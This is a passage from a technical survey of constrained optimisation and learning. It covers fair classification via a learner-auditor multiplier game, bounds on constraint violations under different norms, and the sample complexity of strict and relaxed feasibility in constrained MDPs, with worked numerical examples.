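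Tangri and Calliess avoid the simulator's error by testing on real data from the policy already in use. For each recorded action, they divide the probability that the new policy would have taken it by the probability under the old one. They then weight each recorded cost by the product of these ratios up to that step. The weighted average estimates the new policy's real cost before the robot uses it, and a bad simulator affects only how much data the test needs. But the products can grow very large over a long shift. A ratio of 1.01 at each of 500 steps multiplies to about 145. The method therefore caps the weights. If the cap takes effect, the estimated cost comes out too low, which can make an unsafe policy look safe, so in practice the new policy has to stay close to the old one.

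Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, measure the simulator's error directly. They run a small number of real trials, repeat each in a matching simulation, and add the average difference to the average of many more simulated trials. In their robot manipulation experiments, this reduced the number of real trials needed for a given precision by 20 to 25%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* adds that such methods don't reduce this number when real and simulated outcomes are nearly uncorrelated.

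With 50 paired shifts, the warehouse operator would probably notice that the real battery ends about 0.03 lower than the simulated one. But the operator could miss the collision risk, because at a true collision chance of 0.015 per shift, the robot has a 47% chance of getting through 50 real shifts without hitting anything.

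## Fair classifiers trained against their worst constraint

Tests measure a policy's violation after training, but some training methods also guarantee in advance that the violation will be small. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) applies a common proof of such a guarantee to classifiers meant to make fair decisions about people. A classifier sorts cases into categories, for example loan applications into approvals and refusals. It makes one decision per person, so there is no sequence of states, but the proof also works for policies.

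### Fairness rules as linear constraints

Demographic parity requires a bank to approve the same fraction of applicants from every group. Equalized odds requires equal approval rates among the applicants who would repay, and also among those who would not. Both rules compare averages. Let $\mu_a$ be the approval rate in group $a$ and $\mu_*$ the rate among all applicants. Demographic parity demands $\mu_a = \mu_*$ for every group. With a tolerance $c$, each of these equations becomes two upper limits:

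$$\mu_a - \mu_* \le c, \qquad \mu_* - \mu_a \le c.$$

With two groups, demographic parity has four limits and equalized odds has eight. Agarwal and colleagues write every limit as $\gamma_k(h) \le c_k$, where $h$ is the classifier and $\gamma_k$ is a weighted sum of averages over fixed sets of people. The excess on a limit is $\gamma_k(h) - c_k$. The classifier's decisions must not determine who belongs to the sets. This excludes predictive parity, which compares repayment rates among approved applicants, because a different classifier would approve different people.

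The method also allows a randomised classifier $Q$, which draws one classifier from a list for each decision and is the counterpart of a mixture policy. Its error rate and $\gamma_k$ are weighted averages of the values for the classifiers on the list, and the proof relies on this.

A made-up example shows why randomising helps. A bank has two lending rules to choose from, and the tolerance is 0.05. One group makes up 80% of its applicants and another makes up 20%.

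| Lending rule | Approved, larger group | Approved, smaller group | Approved overall | Smaller group's gap | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate rule | 52.5% | 40% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Equal rule | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.30 |
| Each rule half of the time | 51.25% | 45% | 50% | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The accurate rule exceeds the tolerance by 0.05. The equal rule is 0.05 below the tolerance but makes three times as many errors. The half-and-half mixture just complies, and its error rate of 0.20 is the lowest of any compliant mixture of the two rules. The larger group's approval rate is never more than 0.025 from the overall rate, so it always stays within its limits.

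### A game over the multipliers

Training becomes a game between two parts of the program. The learner chooses the classifier $Q$. The other player, which later authors call the auditor, chooses a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_k \ge 0$ for each limit, and the multipliers may sum to at most $B$. The learner tries to minimise, and the auditor to maximise,

$$J(Q, \lambda) = \mathrm{err}(Q) + \sum_k \lambda_k \big(\gamma_k(Q) - c_k\big).$$

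If $Q$ meets every limit, the auditor can do no better than to set all multipliers to zero. Otherwise its best reply is to put the whole budget $B$ on the most violated limit. With excesses of 0.05 and 0.02 and a budget of 10, this adds 0.5 to $J$, while an even split adds only 0.35. In general,

$$\sum_k \lambda_k \big(\gamma_k(Q) - c_k\big) \le \sum_k \lambda_k \,\mathrm{Viol}(Q) \le B\,\mathrm{Viol}(Q),$$

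and the two ends are equal when the whole budget is on the worst limit.

The learner finds its best reply by solving an ordinary training problem in which different mistakes have different losses. Suppose the auditor puts a multiplier of 0.1 on the limit $\mu_* - \mu_b \le 0.05$ for the bank's smaller group $b$. With $n$ applicants, one more approval in that group raises $\mu_*$ by $1/n$ and $\mu_b$ by $1/(0.2n)$, five times as much, so the penalty falls by $0.1 \times 4/n$. One more approval in the larger group raises the penalty by $0.1/n$. If a wrong decision normally has a loss of 1, a wrong approval now has a loss of 0.6 in the smaller group and 1.1 in the larger one. A correct approval has a loss of −0.4 in the smaller group and 0.1 in the larger one.

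A classifier with access to each applicant's group would approve applicants from the smaller group if their chance of repaying was above 0.3, and those from the larger group if it was above 0.55. Without the penalty, both thresholds would be 0.5. The program needs each applicant's group to compute these costs during training, but the finished classifier doesn't have to use it. Any learning algorithm that accepts such costs can serve as the learner.

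Agarwal and colleagues do not let the auditor jump to its best reply in every round. The program keeps a running total $\theta_k$ of past excesses on each limit, multiplied by a learning rate, and sets

$$\lambda_k = B\,\frac{e^{\theta_k}}{1 + \sum_j e^{\theta_j}}.$$

The 1 in the denominator acts as an extra limit with zero excess, so the multipliers can sum to less than $B$. The learner responds with its best classifier, which changes the totals, and the next round begins. After each round, the program averages all classifiers and all multipliers so far and checks how much either player could gain by deviating from these averages. It stops when neither could gain more than a chosen number $\nu$.

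For demographic parity with $g$ groups, the program needs at most $16B^2 \ln(2g+1)/\nu^2$ rounds, each of which trains a classifier. With two groups, $B = 10$ and $\nu = 0.04$, the bound is about 1.6 million rounds. The program checks after each round whether it can stop, so it may finish earlier.

### From equilibrium to a bound

Let $\hat Q$ and $\hat\lambda$ be the averages when the program stops, and let $Q^*$ be the classifier with the lowest error among those that meet every limit. The auditor could have put all of $B$ on the worst limit, which would have given $\mathrm{err}(\hat Q) + B\,\mathrm{Viol}(\hat Q)$. It cannot gain more than $\nu$ by doing so, and therefore

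$$J(\hat Q, \hat\lambda) \ge \mathrm{err}(\hat Q) + B\,\mathrm{Viol}(\hat Q) - \nu.$$

The learner could have chosen $Q^*$. Since $Q^*$ exceeds no limit and the multipliers are not negative, the penalty on $Q^*$ is at most zero. The learner cannot gain more than $\nu$ by switching either, so

$$J(\hat Q, \hat\lambda) \le J(Q^*, \hat\lambda) + \nu \le \mathrm{err}(Q^*) + \nu.$$

Combining the two inequalities gives

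$$B\,\mathrm{Viol}(\hat Q) \le \mathrm{err}(Q^*) - \mathrm{err}(\hat Q) + 2\nu.$$

Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so the error gap on the right is at most 1, and

$$\mathrm{Viol}(\hat Q) \le \frac{1 + 2\nu}{B}.$$

The left side of the combined inequality is never negative, so the error rate of $\hat Q$ is also at most $2\nu$ above that of $Q^*$. If the limits contradict each other, there is no $Q^*$ and the proof gives no bound.

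With $B = 10$ and $\nu = 0.04$, the largest violation is at most $1.08/10 = 0.108$. This bound is useless for the bank, because the accurate rule has a violation of only 0.05 without fairness training. More rounds would not help much, since the bound stays above $1/B = 0.1$ however small $\nu$ becomes. The bound is loose because it allows for an error gap as large as 1, which would require a classifier that gains much accuracy from a small violation.

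### How much a violation can gain

A training set of finite size allows only finitely many different classifiers, so the search for the best mixture is a linear program. The duality theorem for linear programs then supplies optimal multipliers $\lambda^*$, under which no classifier scores better than $Q^*$:

$$\mathrm{err}(Q^*) \le \mathrm{err}(Q) + \sum_k \lambda^*_k \big(\gamma_k(Q) - c_k\big) \quad \text{for every } Q.$$

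Write $L$ for the sum of these multipliers. Every excess is at most $\mathrm{Viol}(Q)$, so

$$\mathrm{err}(Q^*) - \mathrm{err}(Q) \le L\,\mathrm{Viol}(Q).$$

A classifier that violates the constraint by $\epsilon$ can therefore have an error rate at most $L\epsilon$ below that of the best compliant classifier. In the bank example, the multiplier $L$ is 2, so the accurate rule scores $0.10 + 2 \times 0.05 = 0.20$ and the equal rule scores $0.30 - 2 \times 0.05 = 0.20$, the same as the mixture. The accurate rule violates the constraint by 0.05, and its error rate of 0.10 is $2 \times 0.05 = 0.10$ below the best compliant classifier's 0.20, the largest difference the bound allows.

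This limit on the error gap can replace the crude limit of 1. The combined inequality becomes $B\,\mathrm{Viol}(\hat Q) \le L\,\mathrm{Viol}(\hat Q) + 2\nu$, and if $L$ is below $B$,

$$\mathrm{Viol}(\hat Q) \le \frac{2\nu}{B - L}.$$

With $B = 10$, $\nu = 0.04$ and $L = 2$, the bound is $0.08/8 = 0.01$, about a tenth of the earlier bound for the same training run. It also shrinks in proportion to $\nu$. To guarantee 0.01 with the first formula and the same $\nu$, the designer would need $B = 108$. The worst-case number of rounds grows with $B^2$, so training could take about 117 times as long.

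The budget must exceed $L$ because otherwise the learner could get a better score by violating the constraint. If the bank set $B = 1$, the accurate rule would incur a penalty of only 0.05 and score 0.15, which is better than the compliant mixture's 0.20. The game would then end with the accurate rule, however long it ran.

The designer doesn't know $L$ beforehand but can often bound it. Suppose some classifier $\bar Q$ meets every limit with a margin of at least $\zeta$, the safety margin. Putting $\bar Q$ into the duality inequality gives $\mathrm{err}(Q^*) \le \mathrm{err}(\bar Q) - \zeta L$, so

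$$L \le \frac{\mathrm{err}(\bar Q) - \mathrm{err}(Q^*)}{\zeta}.$$

A rule that approves everyone, or no one, treats all groups alike, so its margin equals the tolerance. The better of these two rules is wrong at most half the time. With a tolerance of 0.05, $L$ is therefore at most $0.5/0.05 = 10$, and a budget of 20 is large enough. With a tolerance of 0.005, the same argument only shows that $L$ is at most 100.

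For a policy, the reward takes the place of accuracy. The values $V_0$ and $V_i$ are linear in how often the policy visits each pair of state and action, so the duality argument applies again. A policy with a largest violation of $\epsilon$ satisfies

$$V_0(\pi) - V_0^* \le L\epsilon,$$

where $V_0^*$ is the best reward of a compliant policy. With $L = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, it can earn at most 0.10 more. Conversely, a policy that earns 0.30 more than any compliant policy must miss some constraint by at least 0.15. In the first bound, the range of possible rewards replaces the 1. If rewards are discounted sums between 0 and 100, a budget of 10 guarantees only a violation of about 10, so the designer has to scale $B$ to the reward.

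### How the cap on the multipliers determines the norm

The proof bounds the largest violation only because the sum of the auditor's multipliers is capped. A different kind of cap would bound a different norm of the violations. The transmitter policy from the first example missed its three service thresholds by 0.02, −0.07 and 0.05, where the negative number means the policy exceeded that threshold. The table shows how much an auditor with $B = 10$ can add to the learner's score under three caps.

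| Cap on the multipliers | Auditor's best reply | Amount added | Violation measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their sum is at most 10 | 10 on the third user | 0.50 | Largest shortfall, 0.05 |
| Their Euclidean length is at most 10 | Proportional to the shortfalls | 0.54 | Euclidean length, 0.054 |
| Each is at most 10 | 10 on the first and third users | 0.70 | Sum of shortfalls, 0.07 |

When each multiplier has its own cap $B$, the auditor puts $B$ on every violated constraint and zero on the rest, which adds $B$ times the sum of the violations. The rest of the proof is the same, with this sum replacing $\mathrm{Viol}$. At a $\nu$-approximate equilibrium, the sum of the violations is at most $(1 + 2\nu)/B$. The refined bound is $2\nu/(B - \lambda_{\max})$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest single optimal multiplier instead of the sum of the optimal multipliers.

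*Pseudonorm Approachability and Applications to Regret Minimization* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2023) proves a general theorem behind these cases. The distance from a point to a convex set, measured in any norm, equals the maximum of a linear expression over the unit ball of the dual norm. The infinity norm and the 1-norm are dual to each other, and the Euclidean norm is its own dual. When the set consists of all points that exceed no limit, the maximum is over the non-negative vectors in that ball, and these vectors are the multipliers.

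A bound on the sum of the violations takes more rounds to reach than the same bound on the maximum. Bounding the sum corresponds to capping each constraint's multiplier separately, which is like having $m$ auditors with a budget of $B$ each. In the usual bounds, the most each auditor could gain after $T$ rounds is proportional to $B/\sqrt{T}$. These gains add up to $mB/\sqrt{T}$, so the number of rounds needed for a given $\nu$ grows with $m^2$. The number grows only with the logarithm of $m$ when the cap is on the sum of the multipliers, which corresponds to bounding the maximum violation.

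### Approachability and the number of constraints

The same choice of norm matters in approachability, a theory that David Blackwell introduced in 1956. A player in a repeated game receives a list of numbers each round instead of a single payoff, and wants the average of these lists to come close to a given set. In a constrained decision problem, the player runs one policy each round, the list contains the amount by which that policy exceeds each limit, and the target is the set of lists with no positive entry. Blackwell measured closeness by Euclidean distance, and earlier work on constrained reinforcement learning did the same.

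Dann and colleagues use the infinity norm instead. Their method keeps a weight on each constraint, and the weights sum to at most 1. In each round, a planning routine finds a policy with a low weighted total cost. A second routine estimates that policy's cost on every constraint, and the program raises the weights of the constraints that the policy exceeded. After $T$ rounds, the mixture of all $T$ policies satisfies

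$$\mathrm{Viol}(\bar\pi) \le O\!\left(H\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{T}}\right) + e_{\text{plan}} + 2e_{\text{est}}.$$

$H$ is the number of steps in a run, $e_{\text{plan}}$ and $e_{\text{est}}$ are the errors of the two routines, and $O$ hides a constant factor. Dann and colleagues compare this with a 2019 method by Miryoosefi and colleagues that uses Euclidean distance. The main term in that method's bound grows with $\sqrt{m}$, because a list of $m$ numbers between 0 and 1 can have a Euclidean length of $\sqrt{m}$. Changing the norm replaces this factor with $\sqrt{\ln m}$.

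They use fairness between groups as an example of a problem with many constraints, since a rule that compares every pair of groups needs one constraint per pair. With fifty groups, that is 1,225 constraints. The square root of 1,225 is 35, and the square root of its logarithm is about 2.7. The square of the ratio between them is about 170, so if the hidden constants are similar, the infinity-norm method would reach the same guarantee in about 1/170 as many rounds.

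The comparison is fair only if the designer cares about the largest violation. The older method bounds the Euclidean length of the vector of violations, and converting a bound on the largest violation into one on that length brings back the factor of $\sqrt{m}$. This version of the method also searches only for a compliant policy and does not maximise reward, though the designer could add a minimum reward as a constraint and raise it step by step.

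In fair classification, Agarwal and colleagues had already used the same exponential weights for their auditor, and their bound on the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of constraints.

### A compliant mixture with non-compliant members

All of these guarantees apply to a mixture, not to its members. The bank's mixture has no violation, yet half of its decisions come from a rule that exceeds the tolerance by 0.05. If one classifier favours the first group by 0.2 and another favours the second group by 0.2, an equal mixture treats the groups alike on average, although neither member does. A mixture can't violate a constraint that all its members satisfy, because its largest violation is at most the average of its members' largest violations.

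Randomising means that two applicants with identical files can get different answers. In *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024) object that a randomised model is harder to explain. They also consider it impractical to store a growing sequence of models, especially for large neural networks.

Agarwal and colleagues tested randomised classifiers on four data sets about income, reoffending, bar exam results and occupations. They measured unfairness as the largest gap between any group's rate and the overall rate, using people who were not in the training data. Their method matched or beat the three alternatives, within statistical uncertainty. Nearly all the methods removed much of the unfairness with little loss of accuracy, and the largest relative loss was in the data on Dutch occupations. The theoretical bound for new applicants needs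 an extra term for sampling error, which is larger for groups with few training examples.

When there are few limits, they also offer a way to get a single classifier. The program tries a grid of multipliers, trains the learner's best reply to each, and keeps the classifier with the preferred balance of accuracy and fairness. This grid search sometimes failed to reach the lowest levels of unfairness on the training data. With four groups, the grid needs three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, which they thought required too much computation.

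The last classifier the program trains can't reliably replace the mixture. In the bank's game, the learner chooses the accurate rule when the multiplier is below 2 and the equal rule when it is above 2. The multiplier rises when the accurate rule violates the limit and falls when the equal rule satisfies it with a margin, so the program can switch between the two rules forever. Neither rule matches the mixture in both accuracy and compliance. If the program stops at an arbitrary moment, the bank gets a rule that either violates the limit or has a 30% error rate.

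### Single neural networks

Elenter and colleagues show that real training runs also oscillate. Their main example is COMPAS, a data set used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The constraints require the prediction to stay nearly the same when only the defendant's recorded gender or race changes. The learner minimises the prediction error plus the constraint violations, each weighted by a multiplier. Each multiplier then rises in proportion to the amount by which its constraint exceeds the limit, or falls if the constraint is below its limit.

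In a run with fairness constraints shown alongside this example, the accuracy settled about halfway through training. From then on, every constraint except one was violated in 30 to 45% of the iterations. At least one constraint was violated in 85% of the iterations shown. This figure is much higher because different constraints fail at different times. If four independent constraints each failed 38% of the time, at least one would fail about 85% of the time.

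In a further experiment on COMPAS with a small neural network, Elenter and colleagues compared the last model from training with a randomised model that drew from many iterations. Although oscillations were frequent, the two models had similar accuracy and their constraint violations were never far apart. A network trained without constraints was slightly more accurate than either but more sensitive to gender and race.

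Their explanation is that a large network can represent almost any function. A learner that can choose any function from a convex set, which contains the average of any two of its members, does not need to randomise, because it can use the averaged function directly. If the losses are also convex, the averaged function has no more error and no larger violations than the mixture. The bank's learner cannot do this because it has only two rules, but a network with many neurons can represent nearly all of the set.

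Let $\xi$ measure how well the network covers the set, so that every function in it has some setting of the network within an average distance of $\xi$. (The authors write $\nu$ for this, but it has nothing to do with the $\nu$ of the game.) Their theorem compares the constraint values of the network with those of $\phi^*$, the best compliant function in the set. It bounds the infinity norm of the difference. Since $\phi^*$ meets every limit, the network's largest violation is at most

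$$M\big[1 + \kappa_1 \kappa_0 (1 + \Delta)\big]\sqrt{\frac{2mM\xi}{\mu_0}\,\big(1 + \|\lambda^*\|_1\big)}.$$

$M$ limits how quickly the losses change with the network's output, $\mu_0$ measures the curvature of the main loss, and $m$ is the number of constraints. Both $\kappa_0$ and $\kappa_1$ grow when the problem is badly conditioned, meaning that small changes have large effects. $\|\lambda^*\|_1$ is the sum of the network's optimal multipliers, and $\Delta$ is the larger of this sum and the corresponding sum for the ideal learner. Strict constraints tend to have large multipliers, which weaken the bound.

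The bound on the violation shrinks to zero as the network becomes richer, but only with the square root of $\xi$, so a bound ten times smaller needs a $\xi$ a hundred times smaller. Even if $M$, $\mu_0$, $\kappa_0$ and $\kappa_1$ all equal 1, with four constraints and multipliers that sum to 2, guaranteeing a violation of at most 0.05 requires $\xi$ to be below 0.0000066. Elenter and colleagues acknowledge that the exact value of $\xi$ is generally hard to determine. The theorem thus explains why larger networks violate the constraints less, but an engineer could hardly use it to certify a particular network. In the COMPAS experiment, the largest violation fell by up to a factor of ten as the model's inputs became richer.

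The theorem also needs several assumptions:

- The losses are convex and smooth in the network's output, and the main loss is strongly convex. They need not be convex in the network's weights, which they almost never are.
- Some function meets every limit with room to spare, and does strictly better on every constraint than the solutions under comparison.
- At the ideal solution, no constraint's gradient is a combination of the others.

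Elenter and colleagues say that the condition on gradients is not straightforward to satisfy, and they leave weaker conditions to future work. As stated, it fails for the parity rules above, because $\mu_a - \mu_* \le c$ and $\mu_* - \mu_a \le c$ have opposite gradients. Applying the condition only to constraints that bind at the solution could avoid this problem, since these two cannot both bind when the tolerance $c$ is positive.

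The theorem applies to networks that minimise the weighted objective at the optimal multipliers, so it does not automatically cover the final model that training produces. A second result covers the best iteration, whose multipliers give the weighted objective its highest minimum. Its bound has extra terms for the step size and for imperfect training, so large multiplier updates loosen the guarantee. The last model performed well in the COMPAS experiment, which the theory makes plausible but does not prove. Constrained decision processes also need separate proofs for the last iterate, and methods that train language models under safety constraints likewise deliver a single network.

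### More classes and several fairness rules at once

*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) extends the 2018 game to allow more than two labels and several fairness rules at once. Demographic parity then requires the rate of each label to be the same in every group, so two groups and five labels give 20 limits. The combined rule adds the limits for equalized odds, and a single auditor divides one budget among all the limits.

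The budget is $B = 1/\delta$, where the user sets the tolerance $\delta$. Most of the experiments use $\delta = 0.05$, so the general bound $(1 + 2\nu)/B = \delta(1 + 2\nu)$ is just above 0.05 in those cases. With $n$ limits, the gap in the game provably shrinks in proportion to $B\sqrt{\ln(n+1)}/\sqrt{T}$, plus an error term for a learner that does not find its exact best reply. The resulting classifier is still randomised.

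The error term could matter when there are three or more labels, because the method gives each training example only one target label and one weight so that it can use standard learning software. With a single weight, the method cannot account for one wrong label being worse for fairness than another, so the learner may miss its best reply. The theorem includes this error in the gap but doesn't bound it.

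Boubekraoui and colleagues tested the method on three data sets with two labels and seven with several. On all seven, it reduced unfairness compared with plain logistic regression, and the statistical effect was large in two thirds of the comparisons. Prediction quality stayed about the same except on the crime and obesity data sets, which had the most labels. The advantage over other fairness methods depended on the underlying classifier. With random forests, a method that rebalances the data before training did best.

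The two-label tests compare the combined rule with the original 2018 method, which enforced one fairness rule at a time. Each single-rule version did best on the rule it enforced. On the Adult income data, however, enforcing only demographic parity made the classifier less fair on two other measures, both based on error rates, than it was without fairness training. The combined version reduced unfairness on all three measures in all three data sets. The auditor can penalise only violations of the limits on its list, so a kind of unfairness that the designer left out can grow even when the largest listed violation is small.

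## Planning from a sampled model with small or zero violation

A program that plans for a transmitter or a robot usually has to estimate from samples how likely the environment is to move from one state to another. A policy that meets a constraint in the estimated model may therefore violate it in the real environment. The number of samples needed depends on whether the designer accepts a small violation or none.

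Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, work out that number for a single constraint. They assume a generative model, a simulator that the program can set to any state and action to draw a random next state. They also assume the simulator is accurate, so any simulator error adds to the errors discussed here.

### Relaxed and strict feasibility

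Relaxed feasibility, the target that Buckley and colleagues use, combines $\epsilon$-feasibility with a reward close to the best:

$$V_0(\hat\pi) \ge V_0^* - \epsilon, \qquad \mathrm{Viol}(\hat\pi) \le \epsilon.$$

Strict feasibility keeps the reward condition but requires a largest violation of zero.

An unlucky set of samples can cause any program to return a policy that misses its target, so both targets allow for a probability of failure. *Learning with Safety Constraints* (HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues, 2020) defines the relaxed target for many constraints by requiring the policy to meet both conditions with probability at least $1-\delta$. The theorems of Vaswani and colleagues hold with probability at least $1-4\delta$, so a designer who wants 95% confidence sets $\delta$ to 0.0125.

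In the other 5% of cases the violation has no useful bound, even under strict feasibility. However, the number of samples grows only with $\log(1/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the probability of failure, so reducing $\delta$ from 5% to 0.005% multiplies the number of samples by at most about 2.6.

### From samples to a mixture policy

The method of Vaswani and colleagues has five steps:

1. The program draws $N$ next states for each pair of state and action. The fraction of draws that end in a given state becomes the estimated probability of moving there.
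2. It adds a small random number between 0 and $\omega$ to each reward, and replaces the threshold $b$ with a shifted threshold $b'$.
3. It finds the best policy in the estimated model for the combined score $r + \lambda_t c$. Here $r$ is the reward from step 2, $c$ is the constraint's score and $\lambda_t$ is the current Lagrange multiplier, which starts at zero. This step has no constraint, so standard planning software can solve it.
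4. It changes the multiplier to $\lambda_t - \eta(\hat V_1(\pi_t) - b')$, where $\hat V_1(\pi_t)$ is the policy's constraint value in the estimated model and $\eta$ is a step size. The multiplier therefore rises when the policy misses $b'$ and falls when it exceeds $b'$. The program keeps it between 0 and a cap $U$, and rounds it to the nearest point on a fine grid.
5. After repeating steps 3 and 4 for $T$ rounds, it returns the mixture policy that draws each of the $T$ policies with equal probability.

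Steps 3 and 4 are the same kind of game that trains a fair classifier. They take computing time but no further samples.

The random additions to the rewards and the rounding of the multipliers make it possible to bound the error of policies chosen using the samples. An error bound that holds only for a policy fixed beforehand does not apply to these policies. Rounding leaves a finite number of possible multipliers, and therefore of planning problems. The random additions make it very likely that every state has a single best action with a clear lead over the second best, so small changes to the model do not change the policy. Vaswani and colleagues use this to show that, for each state and action, the chosen policy belongs to a small set that does not depend on the samples drawn for that pair, which lets them bound the error for the whole set.

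### Optimisation error and sampling error

The mixture $\bar\pi$ can fall short for two reasons. The program stops after finitely many rounds, so in the estimated model the mixture may miss $b'$ by an optimisation error $e_{\text{opt}}$, which the multiplier argument from fair classification bounds. The estimated model also differs from the true one, so the true constraint value may be lower than the estimate by a sampling error $e_{\text{sam}}$. Together,

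$$V_1(\bar\pi) \ge b' - e_{\text{opt}} - e_{\text{sam}}.$$

For relaxed feasibility, the program lowers the threshold to $b' = b - \tfrac{3}{8}\epsilon$, because the best compliant policy may slightly violate the constraint in the estimated model. With the threshold at $b$, the program would then reject that policy and might return a much worse one. Lowering the threshold uses $\tfrac{3}{8}\epsilon$ of the permitted violation, and the remaining $\tfrac{5}{8}\epsilon$ covers the two errors.

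For strict feasibility, the program tightens the threshold to $b' = b + \Delta$. If the two errors add up to at most $\Delta$, the true constraint value cannot fall below $b$. Vaswani and colleagues choose

$$\Delta = \frac{\epsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta}{40},$$

where $\zeta$ is the safety margin, the largest amount by which any policy exceeds the threshold. (Their theorem has 20 in the denominator, but its proof uses 40.)

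Suppose a transmitter serves one user, with a discount factor of 0.9. Perfect service at every step gives a total of 10, and the contract requires an average of 0.90, which is a total of 9. Full power gives perfect service, so $\zeta = 1$. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the numbers are:

| | Relaxed | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold used in the estimated model | 8.8125 | 9.00125 |
| Optimisation error allowed | 0.125 | 0.00025 |
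| Sampling error allowed on the constraint | 0.1875 | 0.001 |
| Service guaranteed in the true model | 8.5 | 9 |

Tightening itself hardly changes the target, from 9 to 9.00125. The expensive part is estimating the service to within 0.001 instead of 0.1875.

### Why tightening needs a safety margin

Some policy must be able to reach the raised threshold, which was impossible for the robot's collision threshold of 1.01.

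A small safety margin also makes tightening expensive in reward. The best compliant policy may look as if it reaches only $b - \Delta$ in the estimated model, while the program demands $b + \Delta$. Closing this gap of $2\Delta$ lowers the reward by at most $2\Delta\lambda^*$, where $\lambda^*$ is the optimal multiplier. Vaswani and colleagues show that $\lambda^*$ is at most $2(1+\omega)/(\zeta(1-\gamma))$, so the loss is at most

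$$\frac{4\Delta(1+\omega)}{\zeta(1-\gamma)}.$$

With their choice of $\Delta$, this is $\epsilon(1+\omega)/10$, or about a tenth of the permitted loss. If the designer set $\Delta$ to 0.1 for the transmitter, the loss could reach about 4 out of a possible 10.

Vaswani and colleagues explain the effect with a choice between two actions, an example that also works for the transmitter. Suppose the transmitter has only two settings and picks one at random at the start of each run. The economy setting saves 10 units of power and gives a total service of $9 - \zeta$. Full power saves nothing and gives $9 + \zeta$. The best compliant mixture uses each setting half the time and saves 5 units. Suppose also that the samples make full power look 0.1 worse than it is, and all other estimates are correct.

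| Safety margin | Power saved with the threshold at 9 | Power saved with the threshold at 8.9 | True shortfall with the threshold at 8.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.74 | 5.26 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 0.10 |

When the margin is 0.1, an estimation error of 0.1 makes full power appear only just to meet the threshold of 9, so the program uses full power all the time and loses the whole saving. If the program may miss the threshold by 0.1, it always saves at least 5 units, which is what the best compliant mixture saves.

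For small errors in the estimated constraint value, the reward lost with the original threshold is roughly the error divided by $4\zeta(1-\gamma)$. Keeping that loss below $\epsilon$ requires an error of order $\epsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$, while relaxed feasibility only requires an error of order $\epsilon$.

### The number of samples

Let $S$ be the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. Apart from constants and logarithms, the total number of samples that Vaswani and colleagues need is

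$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2} \quad \text{(relaxed)}, \qquad \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\zeta^2\epsilon^2} \quad \text{(strict)}.$$

The strict rate is larger by a factor of $1/((1-\gamma)^2\zeta^2)$. The sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so reducing it to $(1-\gamma)\zeta$ times its size takes $1/((1-\gamma)\zeta)^2$ times as many samples. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\zeta = 1$, as for the transmitter, the factor is $1/(0.1^2 \times 1^2) = 100$.

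The factor of 100 leaves out the constants, which also differ between the two proofs. The constant in the strict proof is 2,500 times larger, though much of that difference comes from generous rounding. The formulas show how the number of samples grows, but they would be a poor way to estimate how many samples an actual project needs.

Vaswani and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method can avoid the extra samples that strict feasibility requires. They construct a family of decision problems that differ in a single transition probability. The difference has almost no direct effect on the reward, so a method for the unconstrained problem could ignore it. But it slightly changes a constraint value, which changes how often a compliant policy can choose the rewarding action. Any method that reaches the strict target with high probability must tell these problems apart, which takes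 a number of samples proportional to $SA\ln(1/4\delta)/((1-\gamma)^5\zeta^2\epsilon^2)$. The proof covers small $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ and discount factors close to 1. Other problems with the same safety margin may be easier.

For relaxed feasibility, the rate matches a known lower bound for problems without constraints, so adding the constraint requires almost no extra samples if a small violation is acceptable. The rate doesn't depend on the safety margin, because lowering the threshold itself creates some slack in the constraint.

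The strict method needs a value for $\zeta$ to set $\Delta$. According to Vaswani and colleagues, the program can estimate $\zeta$ to within a factor of two with about $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\zeta^2)$ additional samples, which is no more than the main calculation needs.

### How large is epsilon?

The powers of $1-\gamma$ in these rates are partly due to the scale, because totals can reach $1/(1-\gamma)$. Let $\alpha = (1-\gamma)\epsilon$ and $z = (1-\gamma)\zeta$ be the tolerance and the safety margin as fractions of the full range. The two rates become

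$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)\alpha^2} \quad \text{(relaxed)}, \qquad \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)z^2\alpha^2} \quad \text{(strict)}.$$

On this scale, strict feasibility needs $1/z^2$ times as many samples, whatever the discount factor.

If a contract requires an average service of 0.90, no policy can exceed it by more than 0.10, so the factor is at least 100. For a requirement of 0.99 it is at least 10,000, and for 0.999 at least a million. This method therefore needs the most samples for the constraints that a designer would most like to enforce strictly, such as a very low collision rate. Rare events may need fewer samples than this, because they vary less than the worst case assumed in the proofs.

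Under discounting, even a small $\epsilon$ guarantees little about the distant future. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a threshold of 99 out of a possible 100, a transmitter could give perfect service for 459 steps, switch off forever, and still satisfy strict feasibility, because its discounted total is just above 99. A tolerance of $\epsilon = 1$ would let it switch off after 390 steps. The discount factor matters far more here than the tolerance, so a designer who cares about the distant future has to choose a larger $\gamma$ or a different kind of constraint.

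### Extensions to other settings

Vaswani and colleagues study problems with one constraint and discounted totals, using a simulator that can start from any state. Buckley and colleagues extend their method to many constraints. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) replaces the discounted total with a long-run average. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) does not need such a simulator.

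The table leaves out constants and most logarithms. $m$ is the number of constraints and $H$ is the number of steps in a run.

| Result | Constraints | Setting | Relaxed | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
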